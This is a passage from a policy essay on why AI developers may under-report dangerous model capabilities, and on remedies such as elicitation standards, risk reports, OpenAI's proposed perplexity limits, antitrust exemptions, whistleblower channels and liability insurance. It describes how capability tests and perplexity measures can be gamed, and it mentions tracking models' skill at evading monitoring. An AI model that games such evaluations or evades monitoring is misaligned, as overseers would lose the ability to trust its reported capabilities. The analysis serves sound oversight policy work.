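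The method works only if there is enough time between the alert and the dangerous threshold. Suppose the alert is set at 60 percent of that threshold. If each round of testing finds models 10 percent more capable than the last, the developer has about five rounds to prepare. If ability doubles between rounds, the developer can go from a model just below the alert to one above the threshold in a single round. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody knows how to predict the gap between the alert and the threshold, and that the early ability and the dangerous one might even appear together.

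An easier, cheaper test can serve as the alarm, provided every dangerous model would pass it. The less reliably its scores predict results on the harder test, the lower the score that triggers the alarm has to be, and the more false alarms there will be. The developer also has to publish that score so outsiders can check that it is low enough.

### Testing standards, fuller scores and notice of changes

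A minimum standard for elicitation would stop developers from saving money on a test and then benefiting from the low score that results. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more access than users will have, including a version of the model without safety training and the chance to train it further. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to state-of-the-art elicitation. The American state laws have no such standard. Any fixed list of techniques will go out of date, and a developer could follow it exactly while ignoring a better scaffold that its own engineers use every day.

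A less demanding rule would have developers publish the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget with each score. Readers could then have seen immediately why Google DeepMind's two AI research scores for the same model were so far apart. Bowen and colleagues also want developers to publish results both with and without safeguards. In their chemistry example, GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Reporting only the results with safeguards can therefore make a capable model appear to lack dangerous knowledge. Developers would still need to withhold a few details that could help attackers.

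Requiring developers to give notice before they change a threshold would address the problem of developers rewriting their own rules. At present, a developer can start using a looser threshold before outsiders have seen it. If it had to announce the looser threshold 60 days before using it, it would have to judge any model due for release sooner by the old one, and critics would have time to object. The rule should exempt changes that make a threshold stricter, so that a developer that discovers a new danger can respond immediately. Developers could get around the rule by announcing many changes early and adopting the ones they turned out to need.

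### Risk reports instead of arguments for safety

A post on Redwood Research's blog warned that writing a safety case could bias researchers, because they have to argue that a model is safe. The alternative is a risk report, in which they estimate how dangerous the model is. Haddon-Cave made a similar suggestion after the Nimrod inquiry. One reader of the post doubted that the change would matter, arguing that researchers who avoid writing about extreme dangers in a safety case would be unlikely to start just because the document had a new name.

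Experience so far mostly supports the reader. Anthropic's February 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.6 was called a risk report, but it relied on a survey that nudged staff towards reassuring answers. Even a guide to writing such reports, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), tells developers to "argue why the model is safe to deploy" whenever they start using a substantially riskier model internally.

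The content of the report could matter more than its title. A rule could require developers to estimate the probability that the model is over the threshold, list the strongest evidence for a higher figure, and name the staff who favor a higher figure. It is harder to reach "we estimate 15 percent" by one-sided argument than "the model does not meet our threshold", because anyone who gives a figure of 15 percent is already admitting doubt. Outsiders could also compare estimates across developers. But they would have trouble checking any single estimate, and a company could choose a number just below the level that triggers new duties.

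In *Advanced AI Framework*, its June 2026 proposals for government, Anthropic (2026) recommends requiring large developers to publish risk reports every six months. It also offers a good test of these reports: whether the public version leads readers to about the same conclusion as all of the company's information would. Anthropic's own August report falls somewhat short of this test because the public version left out how close its estimate was to a doubling.

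### The same duties for every developer

A developer that admits its model has a dangerous capability can lose customers to rivals that don't. If every developer had to run the same tests and add the same safeguards, customers would gain less by switching. Anthropic's proposed framework would apply to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. They would publish summaries of the results and certify every year that they had followed their own safety frameworks.

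California has adopted some of this, and New York and Illinois will follow in January. But Delaney and colleagues note that the California and New York laws set no minimum standard for a company's safety plan. Although such laws apply equally to every developer, they can put a more careful company at a disadvantage, because it has to follow its strict plan while a rival with a vague plan has little to follow.

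Anthropic's proposal could also give developers a new reason to deny that their models have dangerous capabilities. Under one of its several options for giving a government agency power over unsafe models, the agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if the developer's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, but could not act on its own view of the risk. A developer would then know that an honest assessment might lead to a ban on its next release. The agency could also act on an independent evaluator's finding, which reduces this problem if the evaluator really is independent.

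### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared standards. The company argues that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said its pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

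OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, which is how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and lower scores are better. A perplexity limit would make the decision nearly automatic, because the developer would report a number and nobody would have to interpret phrases such as "significantly help".

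Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 25 percent. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50 percent, its perplexity is 2, although both models predict the word equally well.

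Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), lists them. The first is that perplexity misses what a model learns by trial and error later in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a better perplexity than o3 but a lower index score, 137 against 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

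Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training so that the score looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. The third is that companies would put more effort into trial-and-error training, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. Kaplan would also track a model's final abilities, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers would find it harder to avoid a limit based on all of these, but they would again have to rely on judgement, particularly for the last measure.

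Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that perplexity is easy to game. They give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but might have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, and think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

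A limit on perplexity would probably slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, but says this may not hold for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. By early December, no group of developers had agreed on a first limit, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both published figures they used to keep secret. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

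### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three publicly agreed. They argue that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Public statements of support are not a binding agreement, but a lawyer may now advise a company not to make them.

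Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that developers need not wait for one. Senators had earlier sought to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By the autumn, Senator Josh Hawley had rejected any exemption at a hearing, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission had questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration had called their bid for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

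Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. But the most common view was that guidance would help, such as Justice Department letters stating whether it would challenge a particular plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission were already revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

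How much protection developers need depends on what they want to agree on. Guidance may be enough for a common standard for elicitation or for publishing scores, since it restricts nobody's output and resembles the technical standards that many industries set. Such a standard alone would make it easier to check a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability. An agreement to delay new models restricts output directly, so it may need a law that imposes the delay on everyone.

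### Selling to vetted customers

A developer loses less by admitting that a model has a dangerous capability if it can still sell the model to people it trusts. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted users, and OpenAI did the same with Astra's strongest hacking functions. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic had no plans to sell Mythos Preview to the general public, because its skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws would have helped attackers.

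In the decision model, conceding costs the developer $500 million. If sales to vetted customers recovered $300 million of that, the developer would concede once the probability of danger reached 10 percent, rather than 25 percent. This applies far more to hacking than to biological weapons, as do the other gains from conceding. Restricted sales also give a company with a few rich customers a reason to exaggerate a danger, and they may leave smaller organisations to defend themselves without the best tools.

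### Staff who disagree and companies that correct themselves

Employees are often the first to know that a developer has weak grounds for denying a dangerous capability. If they can report this safely, a wrong denial is more likely to come out, which makes it riskier for the developer. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who work on serious safety risks and report a substantial danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Anthropic's framework would extend such channels to contractors and ban contracts that restrict reporting.

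These protections suit someone who has seen a lie or a skipped test. They help less when commercial pressure has biased a judgment, because a specialist who thinks a model has a 30 percent chance of having a dangerous capability, when managers say 5 percent, has no violation to report. The Boeing engineer who asked about the single sensor raised the question only inside the company. A company could address such disagreements by recording every assessor's estimate before managers see the results, and publishing the range. Staff might still lower their estimates if managers could tell who made them.

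A developer that finds its own mistake also needs a reason to admit it. Aviation gives pilots one. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and near-misses from American pilots and others. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons.

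An equivalent for AI might protect a developer that promptly reported a capability it had missed, if its earlier denial was honest. Existing rules don't offer this protection. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It keeps the reports out of public records, which protects the company's secrets, but it doesn't promise leniency. Discovering that a model is more capable than its system card suggested also doesn't necessarily count as an incident.

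Confidential reporting is also easier in aviation, because NASA receives reports from a very large number of people about mostly small errors and can hide who sent them. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which company a report concerned. Leniency could also reward a developer that tested carelessly, denied the danger and corrected itself after the launch, unless the developer had to show that its original tests met a minimum standard.

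### Liability insurance

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI developers carry liability insurance, so that they pay for the risk before anyone gets hurt. In the decision model, a developer that denies a capability when there is a 10 percent probability that its model has it leaves others with an expected loss of $1.8 billion. An insurer that had to cover this loss would charge at least that much, so the developer would rather admit the capability at a cost of $500 million. The insurer would also have reason to doubt a convenient test result, because its own money would be at stake. A developer that misled the insurer might lose its coverage.

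Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, but no AI model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that capability thresholds describe. Insurers might therefore charge every developer about the same, which would remove the incentive, or exclude catastrophes from the policy. US law addresses a similar problem with nuclear plants by making each operator buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, while limiting the total they owe. A comparable limit for AI would make insurance possible but leave the public bearing part of the risk. Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages after smaller incidents that could easily have been far worse, so that developers pay for extreme risks before a catastrophe leaves no one able to collect.
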